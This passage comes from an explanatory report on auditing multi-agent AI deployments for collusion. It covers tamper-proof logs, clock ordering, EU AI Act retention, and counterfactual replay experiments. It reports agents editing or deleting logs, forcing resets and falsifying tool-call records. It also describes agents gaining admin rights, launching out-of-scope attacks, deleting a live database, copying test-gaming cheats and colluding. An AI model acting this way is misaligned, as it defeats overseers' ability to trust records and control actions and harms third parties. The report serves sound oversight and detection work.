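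*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) tested this on OpenAI's service with thousands of replies and a fixed seed, the number that determines a model's random choices. Differences were rare and concentrated at a few positions in the text. But an agent may produce thousands of tokens in a task, so even rare differences can change what it does next. The effect can also spread to other agents. If agent 117 quotes 412 in one run and 415 in the next, every agent that sees the quote has a different input.

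A different price on replay therefore doesn't prove that the version changed or that somebody altered the transcript. An auditor has to compare sets of runs instead of single runs. Abraham and Bucknall add that a fixed seed or temperature 0 only reduces variation within one version and cannot guarantee that the provider is still serving that version.

Deployers that run their own models can make results more reproducible. *DiFR* (2025) describes software that performs the additions in the same order whatever the batch size, so results are identical as long as the model, inference software and type of chip stay the same. Reproducibility also depends on the number format. BF16, a common format, keeps fewer digits than FP16, and predicted probabilities fluctuated roughly 5 to 11 times as much with BF16 in tests reported in *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in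 LLM Inference* (2025).

### The 300 agents that changed version

Suppose the invented company's configuration log shows that 300 of its 500 agents moved to a new model version in the week prices rose. Their prices rose by 9%, while those of the other 200 rose by 1.5%. If every agent handles an equal share of the trade, this gives the overall figure:

(300 × 9% + 200 × 1.5%) / 500 = 6%

The comparison is good evidence that something specific to the 300 agents raised prices. A steel shortage that affected both groups equally would explain only about 1.5 percentage points of the increase. If, without the update, the 300 would have raised prices by as much as the 200 did, then the update accounts for the remaining 7.5 points among the 300, or 4.5 points of the overall 6%.

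That conclusion depends on how the company chose the 300. If it updated the agents that trade in steel first, the shortage could explain the whole difference. The auditor should check whether the two groups traded similar goods and whether their prices moved together in earlier weeks. Exact update times also help. If the company updated some agents on Monday and others on Thursday, and each group's prices rose only after its own update, the update is more likely to be the cause. The update may also have affected the 200 indirectly, since the agents trade with one another. In that case, it caused some of their 1.5% too, and 4.5 points is too low an estimate of its effect.

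The comparison does not rule out contact among the 300, because an update can raise prices by changing how agents respond to one another. Suppose 80 of the 500 agents opened the photograph folder that week:

| | Opened the folder | Did not open it |
|---|---|---|
| New version | 60 agents, prices up 25% | 240 agents, prices up 5% |
| Old version | 20 agents, prices up 1.5% | 180 agents, prices up 1.5% |

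These figures give the same averages of 9% and 1.5%, but the new version seems to raise prices modestly by itself and much more when agents have read the folder. The notes seem to have no effect on the old version. An auditor who compared only the versions would have blamed the update and left the folder open. The table is not conclusive either, because the agents that opened the folder may have had harder targets or different customers.

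If all 300 agents had raised prices by 9% whether or not they opened the folder, the folder would be a much less likely cause. The agents could still have used another channel or followed one another's quotes.

The company can make the next comparison more informative by choosing at random which agents to update first and leaving the rest on the old version for a week or two. Random choice would make it unlikely that the updated agents all trade in steel, but it would not show whether any effect of the update came through contact between the agents.

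## Protecting the records and deciding how long to keep them

An auditor who blames a price rise on a model update, or on a note in a shared folder, has to show that the update or note came first, so the deployer needs reliable timestamps and records that nobody has altered. The deployer also has to keep the records long enough for somebody to notice a problem, within what the law and its storage budget allow.

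### Putting events in order

Clocks on different computers drift apart. Suppose the invented company's pricing system runs six minutes slow. Selling agent 117 leaves its note in the photograph folder at 09:14:07. Agent 42 reads it at 09:15:30 and raises its quote at 09:20:00. The pricing system records the increase at 09:14:00, seven seconds before the note was left, so an auditor would wrongly conclude that the note had no influence.

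The usual remedy is to have every machine regularly check a common time server and correct its clock. On a company's own network, this normally keeps clocks within a few milliseconds of one another, which is precise enough for agents that take seconds to act. The company should also log the corrections. An auditor who sees that the pricing system's clock jumped forward six minutes at noon knows that the morning's times were wrong, and by roughly how much.

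Each action needs its own timestamp. If agent 42's transcript shows only that it started at 08:00 and stopped at 17:00, the note, the reading and the increase could have happened in any order between those times. When Wijk and colleagues tested their estimates of such missing times, about one in ten was off by more than a minute. Those estimates are accurate enough to follow an attack over several days, but a one-minute error could make an agent's objection to a risky step appear to come after the step instead of before it.

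### Logical clocks

Even good clocks cannot reliably order two events that happen a millisecond apart on different machines. A logical clock gets round this by counting events instead of measuring time. The computer scientist Leslie Lamport published the standard version in 1978. The infrastructure keeps a counter for each agent, adds 1 at every event and attaches the counter to whatever the agent writes. When an agent reads a message, its counter changes as follows:

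new counter = max(agent's counter, message's counter) + 1

In the invented company, the counters might run like this:

| Event | Calculation | Counter |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 117 writes the note | 6 + 1 | 7 |
| Agent 42 reads the note | max(3, 7) + 1 | 8 |
| Agent 42 raises its quote | 8 + 1 | 9 |
| Agent 203 raises its quote | 4 + 1 | 5 |
| Agent 203 reads the note | max(5, 7) + 1 | 8 |

An effect always has a higher number than its cause, as long as the contact went through a system that passes the counters on. Agent 203's increase is numbered 5 and the note is numbered 7, so the note did not cause the increase, whatever the machines' clocks show. However, a higher number does not prove that the note caused an increase. Agent 42's increase has a higher number than the note, but so might an increase by a busy agent that never opened the folder.

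A vector clock removes this ambiguity. Every event carries a list with one counter for each agent, and event A could have influenced event B only if no counter in A's list is higher than the matching counter in B's. With 500 agents and four bytes per counter, the list takes 2 KB, as much as a typical message in the example. The company can get the same information with less storage by numbering each agent's actions in sequence and recording which agent read which message. An auditor can then follow the links to find every action that a note could have influenced.

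Logical clocks miss any contact that doesn't pass a counter between agents. For example, agents 117 and 42 might exchange notes on an outside website, or just watch each other's public prices. The auditor then has only ordinary timestamps for working out the order of events, so the company needs both logical and ordinary clocks.

### Keeping agents away from the log

Some of OpenAI's agents noticed that they could edit or delete logs stored in the isolated environments where they ran. They correctly concluded that OpenAI would not rely on those copies, but a few tried to change or delete them anyway. Others tried to make their machines reset, which would have wiped recent activity from their transcripts. The investigators saw none of these attempts erase anything from a transcript, but ordinary resets did erase some activity. A deployer should therefore send each record to a separate system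 as soon as the action finishes and not rely on anything stored where an agent works.

Copying records late can leave doubt about whether agents altered them first. OpenAI copied the agents' message board on 20 July, but by 19 July agents had gained administrator rights over the machines that hosted it. Wijk and colleagues could not rule out that agents had altered the board in an important way, though they think it unlikely because the agents had little reason to and the investigators saw no successful attempt. If OpenAI had copied the board every night to a place the agents could not reach, the investigators could have compared the copies.

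The program that writes the log should have its own account and credentials, which no agent can use. The agents' machines should be able to send records to it but not read or change the stored records. The storage should be append-only, meaning that new records can be added but existing ones can't be changed or deleted until a set date. Many cloud companies offer this. The restriction should also apply to administrators, since an agent that steals an administrator's password could otherwise remove it.

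### Linking records in a hash chain

With append-only storage alone, an outside auditor has to trust whoever runs it. A hash chain lets the auditor check for changes. The log writer calculates a value for each record from that record and the value before it:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ rᵢ)

Here rᵢ is the record, hᵢ₋₁ is the previous value, ‖ means joining the two, and H is a hash function such as SHA-256.

In a toy version, each record is a quoted price. The chain starts from 0, and each new value is found by multiplying the previous value by 7, adding the price and keeping the last three digits. Suppose somebody later changes the first price from 412 to 402.

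| Record | Price | Value when written | Value recalculated after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 412, later changed to 402 | 412 | 402 |
| 2 | 415 | 7 × 412 + 415 = 3,299, so 299 | 7 × 402 + 415 = 3,229, so 229 |
| 3 | 420 | 7 × 299 + 420 = 2,513, so 513 | 7 × 229 + 420 = 2,023, so 023 |

The change affects every later value, so an auditor who knows the last one should be 513 can tell something is wrong. Anyone could find other prices that also give 513 under this simple rule, but nobody knows a practical way to find a second set of records that gives the same final value under SHA-256.

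Someone who controls the whole log can change a record and recalculate everything after it. They can also cut off the last hundred records and leave a shorter chain that looks intact. The company could send the latest value and the number of records to an outside auditor every hour. Any change to records from before the last delivery would then be detectable, and the deliveries would take up almost no space.

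A hash chain cannot correct a record that was false when written. Suppose agent 42 sends a customer a quote of 450, but the result recorded in its transcript shows 412. The chain will preserve the 412. It also cannot reveal an action that nobody recorded.

To find such errors, the company needs a second log from an independent source, such as the mail server that sent the quote or the network equipment that carried it. Two logs that copy the agent's account will match even if that account is wrong. A network log often shows only the time, size and destination of a message, because encryption hides the text. It can reveal a connection missing from the transcript, but not a false price. To catch false prices, the company could have agents send all quotes through a gateway that stores the text before passing it on.

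### Altered records at OpenAI

Wijk and colleagues found altered tool-call records in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated. All the cases they found were small tests and easy to spot. They found no larger or subtler alterations when they looked for them, but could not rule them out. They reason that if agents had hidden something serious, some cases of middling severity should have turned up. This argument is fair, but it depends on the quality of the search, which missed some alterations the investigators knew about. They therefore expect the true share to be somewhat higher than 7%.

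OpenAI said in its own technical report, published the same day, that it had observed attempts to manipulate these records, but that none affected the logs "that our graders or monitors ultimately see".

The two statements seem to conflict. The investigators found the alterations in transcripts OpenAI gave them. They also guessed that any model OpenAI might have used to check how agents obtained their answers would have read transcripts like these.

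Both statements could still be true. OpenAI's graders and monitors may read a separate record of what the tools did, which the investigators never received. OpenAI may also count a log as affected only if somebody changes it after it is written. By that standard, a log that accurately stores a false result is unaffected, and the investigators saw no agent rewrite its transcript. The two organisations may also have looked at different runs, because OpenAI reviewed training as well as evaluations.

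OpenAI had commented on drafts of the investigators' report, but the investigators had not seen OpenAI's. OpenAI was therefore in a better position to explain the difference, but did not. The investigators' claim is better supported, since they counted the cases and described one, while OpenAI gave a general assurance about logs that it did not identify. Other deployers can avoid this confusion by stating which log their monitors read and giving auditors that same log.

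### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act requires logs only for "high-risk" AI systems. These are mainly systems for sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring, and safety-related systems in products covered by the laws listed in Annex I.

| Provision | Who has the duty | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Article 12 | Whoever builds the system | The system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime |
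| Article 19 | The provider | Keep the logs under its control for at least six months |
| Article 26(6) | The deployer | Keep the logs under its control for at least six months |

The six months are a minimum. According to the European Commission's *Article 26*, the period must suit the system's purpose, and other laws, particularly data-protection law, can change it. Banks and other financial institutions keep the logs with the documents that financial law already requires. Under the Act, a company that builds a system on another firm's model and puts it into service under its own name can count as that system's provider, and so have both sets of duties.

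None of these logging duties applies yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for the products in Annex I, but did not change the wording of the three provisions. The Omnibus took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*. Systems already in use before the postponed dates are generally exempt until their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

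The required logs would probably not reveal coordination. One reason is that the invented company would probably have no duty to keep them, since negotiating the price of steel is not among the uses in Annex III.

A company with high-risk agents could also comply with the EU AI Act without recording what the agents said to one another. *Article 12*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires logs of events that help identify risks and major changes, and help monitor the system in use. It does not mention messages between agents, their recipients or their readers. It lists minimum fields only for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical traits. These fields include the start and end times of each use, which are similar to the times that OpenAI's investigators had and found insufficient.

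The law could be read more strictly. If two hiring agents agreed to reject the same applicants, their messages would help identify a risk to those applicants' rights, so the law arguably requires the system to record those messages. The Commission must issue guidelines on applying Articles 12 and 26 and could settle the point there. The Omnibus names "Agentic AI" in a list of codes for the bodies that assess AI systems, but that list adds no duty to log anything.

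Article 26(6) of the EU AI Act covers only logs under the deployer's control, so it does not require a deployer that uses a hosted model to keep reasoning traces that the provider never hands over. If agents from two companies colluded, each company would keep its own logs, and the Act does not require a common identifier for matching them.

### The precedent in financial trading

Financial regulators faced a similar problem when computer programs took over much of the trading in shares and other securities. The EU's main trading rules, the MiFID II directive and the MiFIR regulation, are a useful precedent because they require firms to record which program did what.

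In the British version of the rules, the article *Identification of the relevant parties* requires trading venues to record who submitted each order, which person or algorithm made the investment decision, and which was responsible for carrying it out. Recording these roles separately would be useful for agents too. If one of the invented company's agents sets a price and another sends it to the customer, an auditor with a log that names only the sender would investigate the wrong agent.

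Investment firms keep matching records. *Content and format of order records*, from Britain's financial regulator, the FCA, gives each algorithm a code of up to 50 letters and digits. Each order also gets a code before the firm processes it or sends it on, so an investigator can follow it from the start. The European Commission set the format for trading venues in 2016 because venues have to pass these records to the authorities. A common format lets an investigator combine records from several venues, which would be the hardest step for two companies with differently designed agent logs.

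Traders must also synchronise their clocks. Under the EU's 2017 rule, high-frequency trading firms had to stay within 100 microseconds of the official time. A&O Shearman's *Technical standards on consolidated tape under MiFIR published in OJ* reports that a new regulation replaced this rule from 2 March 2026. The replacement, the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation* (2025), also covers business clock synchronisation. Agents that negotiate by email do not need this precision, but the rules show that a regulator can set and enforce a clock standard for a whole industry.

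MiFIR requires firms and venues to keep order data for five years, ten times the AI Act's minimum. MiFID II also requires firms to record telephone calls and electronic messages about certain transactions. This rule is the closest to a duty to keep a message log, but lawmakers wrote it with human traders in mind, and it is unclear whether it covers notes exchanged between two of a firm's own programs.

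These records would help reveal coordination between trading algorithms but would not prove it. An investigator could see that two algorithms repeatedly raised their prices within a second of each other, but not whether they had been in contact. An algorithm's code may also cover many running copies, so it cannot fully replace an agent identifier. None of this applies to ordinary trade in steel.

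### Limits on keeping personal data

Agents' records contain a lot of information about people. The invented company's transcripts include emails from suppliers' sales staff, and its register shows which employee delegated each task. The AI Act does not override data-protection law, and the Omnibus restates that EU law on personal data applies to data handled under the Act.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires a company to have a specific purpose for keeping personal data, to keep only the data necessary for that purpose, and to delete the data when the purpose ends. A weak purpose such as "We might want to investigate something one day" is much worse than "We keep negotiation transcripts for six months to detect collusion between our agents, and nobody uses them to assess staff", as long as the company does what the second statement says.

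A deployer whose system is not high-risk cannot rely on Article 26(6), so the company has to find its own justification for keeping records for six months. Where the article does apply, it justifies keeping the system's automatic logs, but not necessarily every email that an agent read.

The company could borrow safeguards that the Omnibus sets for a different task, testing AI systems for bias with sensitive data such as people's ethnicity or health. Among other things, the tester must replace names with codes, limit and document who sees the data, and delete the data when the work or the retention period ends, whichever comes first. Following these safeguards would not by itself make an audit of agents lawful, but it would answer many of the objections that employees are likely to raise.

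Removing a record from a hash chain breaks the chain, so the company can put only a hash of each message in the chain and store the text elsewhere. It can then delete the text without breaking the chain. To stop anyone from guessing a short message from its hash, the company should add a long random number to each message before hashing it, store that number with the text, and delete both together.

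### How much data 500 agents produce

Suppose that every day, each of the invented company's 500 agents sends 200 messages of 2 KB each and handles 5 million tokens of text, at about four bytes per token. Suppose also that the model has 60 layers, each producing 8,192 activations per token at two bytes per activation. One gigabyte (GB) is a billion bytes, a terabyte (TB) is 1,000 GB, and a petabyte (PB) is 1,000 TB.

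| Invented example | Calculation | Per day | Over six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages | 500 × 200 × 2 KB | 0.2 GB | 37 GB |
| Transcripts | 500 × 5 million × 4 bytes | 10 GB | 1.8 TB |
| All activations | 500 × 5 million × 60 × 8,192 × 2 bytes | 2.5 PB | 450 PB |

Cost is a poor reason not to keep messages and transcripts. At an assumed price of $25 per terabyte per month, storing six months of messages would cost about $1 a month, and six months of transcripts about $46. Storing all the activations would cost about $11 million a month. The real price may differ, but even if it were ten times higher or lower, companies could afford to store the text and most could not afford to store the activations.

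The figure for transcripts assumes that the company stores each piece of text once. If an agent makes 100 calls and each adds the same amount of text, software that records the whole chat history at every call stores 1 + 2 + … + 100 = 5,050 portions instead of 100. The company's 10 GB a day would become about 500 GB. The company can avoid this by storing each portion once and referring to it by its hash in later entries.

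A company that runs its own model rarely needs to store activations, because it can recalculate them by running the saved text through the same weights, though rounding may make the results differ slightly. A model of this shape has very roughly 50 billion weights, which take up about 100 GB at two bytes each. A company that uses a hosted model normally cannot get activations without the provider's help.

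### How long to keep each record

A deployer should keep records for longer than it might take to notice a problem. According to OpenAI, an agent wrote the first known file to the package repository on 20 April 2026, and the first message to other agents followed on 12 May. The alert that led OpenAI to stop the evaluations came on 19 July, 90 days after the file and 68 days after the message. A company that deleted its logs after 30 days would have lost the records of both by then. A company that kept them for 90 days would have been about to delete the record of the first file on the day of the alert.

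One incident is not enough to set a general rule, and quiet collusion over prices could easily take longer to notice than an attack on another company. Doubling the 90 days gives about six months, the same as the AI Act's minimum. For the invented company, a reasonable schedule would be:

| Records | Keep for | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Agent identifiers, model versions, hash-chain values, decisions about alerts | 2 years | An auditor needs them to interpret everything else, and they take up little space |
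| Messages, with who read them and when | 13 months | Many contracts renew yearly, so an auditor can compare one renewal with the last |
| Transcripts, including any reasoning traces | 6 months | This is twice the delay at OpenAI, and transcripts contain the most personal data |
| Activations | Do not store routinely | They take up about 250,000 times as much space as the text |

Thirteen months of messages would take up about 80 GB. The company should review the schedule once it knows how long it takes to detect its own problems. If it detects most of them within a month, it will struggle to justify keeping everybody's emails for six months, but finding one that began seven months earlier would show that six months was too short.

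### Freezing records after an alarm

A retention schedule can destroy evidence while people are still deciding whether they need it. The company therefore needs a freeze, which suspends deletion when an alarm goes off. It could work like this:

1. The alarm starts the freeze automatically. This protects the records even when the people on duty misjudge an alert, as OpenAI's did in June.
2. The freeze covers every agent that used the suspect channel, and an equal number chosen at random from those that did not. An auditor needs the second group for comparison.
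3. It reaches back to the oldest records the company still has, because the first contact may have come months before the alarm.
4. Staff copy a machine before they wipe it. After its July alert, OpenAI reinstalled the machines it knew the agents had compromised and rebuilt the cluster. This is sound containment, but it destroys any evidence on the machines that nobody has copied.
5. The company asks its provider and trading partners to keep their own records of the same period.
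6. After 30 days, somebody outside the team that runs the agents decides whether to extend the freeze, and writes down why.

If 80 of the company's agents had opened the photograph folder, the freeze would cover 160 agents. Six months of their transcripts would take up about 0.6 TB and cost about $15 a month to store at the assumed price.

The limits on a freeze's scope and duration matter because most alarms will probably be false. If an alarm went off every week and each one stopped all deletion for 30 days, the company would never delete anything, and a data-protection authority would be right to object. With a narrower freeze, the company can let even a doubtful alarm trigger one, then lift the freeze if the alarm turns out to be false.

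## Building baselines from counterfactual runs

The invented company's frozen records can show that 80 agents opened the photograph folder and then raised their prices, but not what those agents would have charged without the folder. The other 420 agents' prices are a poor estimate of this, because the 80 may have been different from the start. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* raises a similar doubt about the OpenAI incident. Agents were unlikely to find the message board unless they were already exploring ways to cheat, which may have made them more receptive to what they read there.

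A counterfactual run avoids this problem, because the experimenter decides which agents get the channel.

### What a counterfactual run estimates

Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, rebuilt 96 reported incidents involving AI agents as offline simulations. They paired each with a matched control that lacks only the cause the report blames. If h is the harm and H is the blamed cause, the effect for a given model is:

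τ = Pr[h | do(H)] − Pr[h | do(¬H)]

Here do(H) means that the experimenter puts the cause in place, instead of looking for cases where it happened to be present, and do(¬H) means that the experimenter removes it. In one incident, a Replit coding agent deleted a customer's live database in July 2025. In the simulation, the agent's software tests use the live database, and in the control they use a temporary one. Current models wiped the live data in about half of the incident runs and in none of the 15 control runs, so τ is about 0.5.

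These incidents each involved a single agent, but the same formula works for collusion. H is now contact between agents, and h is an outcome the deployer would reject, such as a quote above a set limit. The outcome can also be a number, such as a price rise. The effect is then the average rise with the folder minus the average rise without it.

If the two versions differ in anything besides H, the estimate also includes the effect of that difference. Wang and colleagues therefore compare the files, tools and prompts of each pair. They also reject any simulation that adds pressure or hints that were not in the original report, since it would test a different claim.

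An average effect can't prove what caused a single breach. Suppose agent 42 exceeds its price limit in 30 of 100 runs with the folder and in 10 of 100 without it. If the folder never prevents a breach, it causes 20 of the 30, or about two thirds. The company could say that the folder probably, but not certainly, caused agent 42's breach on Monday.

### Five designs

In *AI agents fall for peer group pressure*, Laurmaa quotes an OpenAI agent that knew its attack was out of scope and went ahead anyway: "task impossible, peers doing it". The agent gave two reasons, and its transcript alone cannot show which mattered. Counterfactual runs that change one reason at a time can separate their effects.

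| Design | What changes | Rival explanation it tests | In the invented company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent alone | The other agents disappear | The agent would have done the same by itself | Agent 42 negotiates with no colleagues |
| Channel removed | One means of contact disappears | The agents were in contact, but it made no difference | Agents cannot read one another's notes in the folder |
| Partner replaced | A script or a different model takes one agent's place | The result depends on who the partner is, for example a copy of the same model | A script posts in place of agent 117 |
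| Neutral messages | The content changes, but not the number or length of messages | Any extra text would have had the same effect | Price notes become photo captions |
| Solvable task | The task becomes possible | The agents had no permitted way to succeed | Profit targets fall to a level that agents can meet |

Running an agent alone is the simplest design and the easiest to get wrong, because a lone agent often has different instructions as well as no teammates. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems with one faulty test that they could pass only by a forbidden cheat. When working alone, 7% of agents cheated, compared with 33% of agents in teams in the first round, before they had seen any teammate's work. The cause was an extra sentence in the team instructions, which said that code passing the visible tests is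 accepted. When lone agents were given that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents whose instructions omitted it.

Removing a channel can also do more than cut off contact between agents. If agent 117 stores reminders for itself in the folder, deleting the folder deletes those too. The company should instead let each agent see its own notes but not those of other agents. It should also watch the other channels during the run, since agents may start communicating there instead.

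A scripted partner says the same thing in every run, which makes runs easier to compare, but an agent might not choose those words. In one of Vaid's experiments, agents copied a cheat written by another agent in 48 of 84 runs, but copied one written by the experimenters in only 11 of 84. But Laurmaa found that messages from agents that had really broken a rule were no more influential than scripted ones. Reusing recorded messages is safest where the company has them.

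Neutral messages help test whether agents are reacting to what a message says or just to being interrupted. Wang and colleagues used this control to show that the content of a safety warning reduced harm. When a warning after each tool result named the hazard and its consequence, harm fell for all five models they tested, to 2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. A note of the same length that did not mention the hazard left harm at 83% to 98%.

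The company can combine two designs to separate an impossible task from the influence of peers. Suppose it replays the week in four versions and gets these price rises:

| Invented results | Notes hidden | Notes visible |
|---|---|---|
| Targets that agents can meet | 4.0% | 4.2% |
| Targets that agents cannot meet | 4.1% | 6.0% |

The targets and the notes each have little effect alone, but together they add about two percentage points. If the company had changed only the targets, with the notes hidden, it would have concluded that the targets didn't contribute to the rise. Most of the rise remains in every version, so the company should next run a version without the report of the steel shortage.

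### Restarting from a saved state

Replaying a whole week takes a lot of compute, and the agents may never reach the situation the auditor wants to study. The auditor can instead restart an agent just before the key decision and change one piece of the information it has.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues used this method at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (2026). During an AISI evaluation in July 2026, Anthropic's Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project run by a real person unconnected to the test. The model had described the people it was attacking as simulated.

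The investigators took the transcript up to just before the submission and had it condensed into a summary, as agents routinely do when their history grows too long. They edited the summary and let the model continue from it for up to 50 turns. A simulator without internet access answered the model's tool calls.

They added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the target was a real person on the real internet, but Mythos 5 still attacked in every run. When they also added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 runs. A simple lack of information therefore does not explain the attack, and the original transcript alone could not have shown this.

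In the invented company, the auditor could restart agent 42 at 09:15:00, thirty seconds before it read the note, and give it the real note in half of the runs and a photo caption in the other half. A restart at 09:19 would be too late, because the note would already be in the agent's input. To restart the agent faithfully, the company needs to have saved:

- the full input to the model at that moment, including earlier messages, tool results and any reasoning that the model could still see;
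- the model version;
- the files and memory the agent could open, as they were at 09:15:00 and not as they are now;
- the time and the state of any unfinished negotiation;
- the same records for every other agent that has to respond during the run.

Counterfactual runs need an agent's full input, because its own notes leave too much out. Vaid gave agents two problems in a row, and during the first, some of them saw a teammate's cheat get accepted. When the same conversation continued into the second problem, 70% of those agents cheated again, compared with 32% of agents that had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. An auditor who restarted agents from their notes would have missed most of the effect.

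Recorded replies also become unusable once the rerun differs from the original run. If agent 42 quotes 405 this time, the customer's recorded reply to 412 doesn't apply, and a simulator has to generate a new one. The company can rely less on the simulator by comparing only the first quote after each restart. That would show whether the note changed the agent's decision, but not how the rest of the market would have responded.

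### Measuring collusion by its cost

A counterfactual run needs an outcome to compare. In COLOSSEUM, Nakamura and colleagues measure how far a group of agents moves the system away from its intended objective. Their agents share out software tasks, schedule hospital patients or arrange meetings, and each environment has a score, F, that the whole team should maximise. A group S of at least two agents is Δ-collusive if:

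F(x*) − F(x̃ₛ, x̄₋ₛ) ≥ Δ

Here x* is the set of choices the agents make in normal operation, x̃ₛ is what the suspected group chose, and x̄₋ₛ is a fixed baseline for everyone else's choices. Δ is a positive threshold that the auditor sets.

Suppose three of the invented company's selling agents each handle one customer, and F is their total profit in thousands of dollars. Agents 117 and 42 privately agree to swap customers because this makes their individual targets easier to reach.

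| Invented example | Intended assignment | After the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 117 | 50 | 35 |
| Agent 42 | 30 | 20 |
| Agent 203 | 20 | 20 |
| Total, F | 100 | 75 |

The loss is 25, so the pair is Δ-collusive at a threshold of 10 but not at 30. Two agents that swapped customers by mistake would produce the same loss, so the auditor also has to compare runs with and without contact. The definition can also miss collusion. If agents share customers' highest accepted prices and profits rise, F rises and the loss is negative. A company that objects to this has to account for it in F, for example by subtracting a penalty for every quote based on a shared price.

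For most comparisons between models, Nakamura and colleagues use a related measure called coalition advantage. An agent's regret is how much more it could have scored by changing only its own choice. Coalition advantage is the average regret of the agents outside the group minus the average regret of those inside it. If each outsider could have gained 6 more points and each member of the pair only 2, the pair's advantage is 4.

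In the main experiment, the researchers added a private channel between two randomly chosen agents. Nobody told the agents to collude, and the task instructions stayed the same. The researchers ran 19 models with and without the channel, using the same ten random set-ups each time. In a second version, they told the pair to maximise its joint score. Another model read the conversations and rated collusion from 0 to 5.

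| Change when the private channel was added | Ordinary instructions | Told to favour the pair |
|---|---|---|
| Models whose pair gained any advantage | 11 of 19 | 15 of 19 |
| Models whose collusion rating rose by at least 1 point | 2 of 19 | 15 of 19 |

The gain in 11 of 19 models is weak evidence that the channel had an effect. If the channel did nothing, 11 or more models would still show a gain about one time in three. Across all the models, the average gain in advantage was 0.31, with a 95% interval from −0.52 to 1.19, so the experiment did not detect a change in actions. The rating of the agents' conversations did rise, by 0.51 points (0.35 to 0.71). Nakamura and colleagues therefore describe this unprompted collusion as mainly attempted, although their abstract says that most models show a propensity to collude.

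They then extended the test of GPT-4.1 mini to 50 set-ups and found a gain in advantage of 2.18 (0.07 to 4.30). But they chose that model because its first result was large, and they call the finding exploratory. The experiment also can't separate the effect of secrecy from the effect of having an additional place to talk. A third condition, with an extra channel that everyone can read, would help.

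The agents that planned to collude may have acted normally because others had already taken the tasks they wanted. Nakamura and colleagues tested this by letting a colluding pair of Kimi K2 agents choose first. The pair still made no significant gain, which suggests that the agents failed to take better options that were available. For the invented company, a written plan to raise prices would therefore be a reason to check the quotes, but it wouldn't show how much damage was done.

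### How agents influence one another

Vaid mainly asked what makes a cheat spread. Vaid ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, most of them running on GPT-5.6 Luna, and fixed the design and analysis of each experiment in advance. In teams of live agents, 94% of agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat went on to cheat, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. This comparison has the same weakness as the evidence from the company's 80 agents, because an especially tempting problem could have led each member of a team to cheat independently. Vaid therefore planted cheats in the teams' shared record and changed one feature at a time, usually with 84 agents in each condition.

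| What Vaid changed | Cheated without the change | Cheated with it |
|---|---|---|
| Added one accepted cheat to the record | 44% | 96% |
| Presented the cheat as a teammate's instead of the agent's own earlier attempt | 72 of 84 | 84 of 84 |
| Added a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance | 96% | 68% |
| Had the cheater recommend the cheat in the team chat | 54 of 84 | 53 of 84 |
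| Had an honest agent warn against it in the chat | 54 of 84 | 18 of 84 |

The planted cheats are strong evidence of influence because the experimenter controlled who saw them. They influenced agents partly by showing that the system tolerated cheating and partly by showing how to cheat. Seeing a working cheat with no name attached raised cheating among lone agents from 4 of 60 to 12 of 60, and attributing it to an accepted teammate made no difference. The invented company's folder could influence agents in both ways. Other agents could learn what to charge from a note that customer 88 accepted 412, and the note's presence suggests that sharing such figures is normal.

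The size of the effect depended on the model. When agents could see one accepted cheat, GPT-4.1's cheating rate rose from 9% to 86%, while GPT-5.6 Terra's rose from 17% to 58%. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 runs where it could see a cheat. A baseline from one model version therefore can't be used for another. Every task was a programming problem, and agents copied one another without agreeing on anything, so the study is better evidence of how misconduct spreads than of how agents form a cartel.

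Laurmaa, an engineer at the security company Check Point, describes an experiment closer to office work. An agent on a finance team had to produce a report that required a file from a folder it was forbidden to open. It could obey the rule only by saying that it was blocked. Before each step, it read a board with updates from ten scripted teammates. Some first agreed to respect the rule and later posted that they had changed their minds and opened the folder.

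The agent broke the rule in 44% of runs with no such reversals, 74% with four and 98% with eight. Open persuasion had the opposite effect. In a separate series with a baseline of 33%, violations fell to between 9% and 17% when teammates insisted that the restriction had been lifted, argued that breaking it was worth the consequences or asked for a favour in return. A monitor that flagged only agents urging one another to break rules would therefore have missed the reversals, which were more dangerous.

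In more than 400 violations after a reversal, the agent never named a teammate as a reason. About 90% of the time it gave no explanation. When it did give one, it cited an unverified message saying the restriction had been lifted. Laurmaa concludes that investigators need every message an agent received before it acted, in order. Vaid's agents, by contrast, often wrote that they copied earlier cheats because those cheats had been accepted.

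Laurmaa does not name the model or give the exact number of runs in each condition, and Check Point sells protection against this kind of behaviour. The researchers also adjusted the scenario until the agent broke the rule about half the time. The rise from 44% to 98% therefore shows that teammates can sway an agent that could go either way, but it does not show that nearly all agents would follow their teammates in ordinary work.

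### Forcing one price cut

Agents can keep prices high without exchanging messages, so removing a communication channel may change nothing. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano et al., 2020) describes a different test. Simple learning programs set prices against one another in a simulated market and settled on prices above the competitive level. The researchers then forced one program to cut its price for a single round and let both continue as usual. The rival cut its price in response, and over the following rounds both prices climbed back to roughly where they had been.

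High prices alone could have meant that the programs had failed to learn to compete. Their response to the price cut showed that they had learned to punish undercutting and then return to high prices, which is how cartels enforce their agreements.

The invented company could try this in a simulated market by making agent 42 cut its quoted price by 5% for one day. The table shows three ways the other selling agents' average price might change in response, with the price before the cut set to 100.

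| Invented example | Ignored | Briefly matched | Punished |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day of the cut | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 day later | 100 | 97 | 90 |
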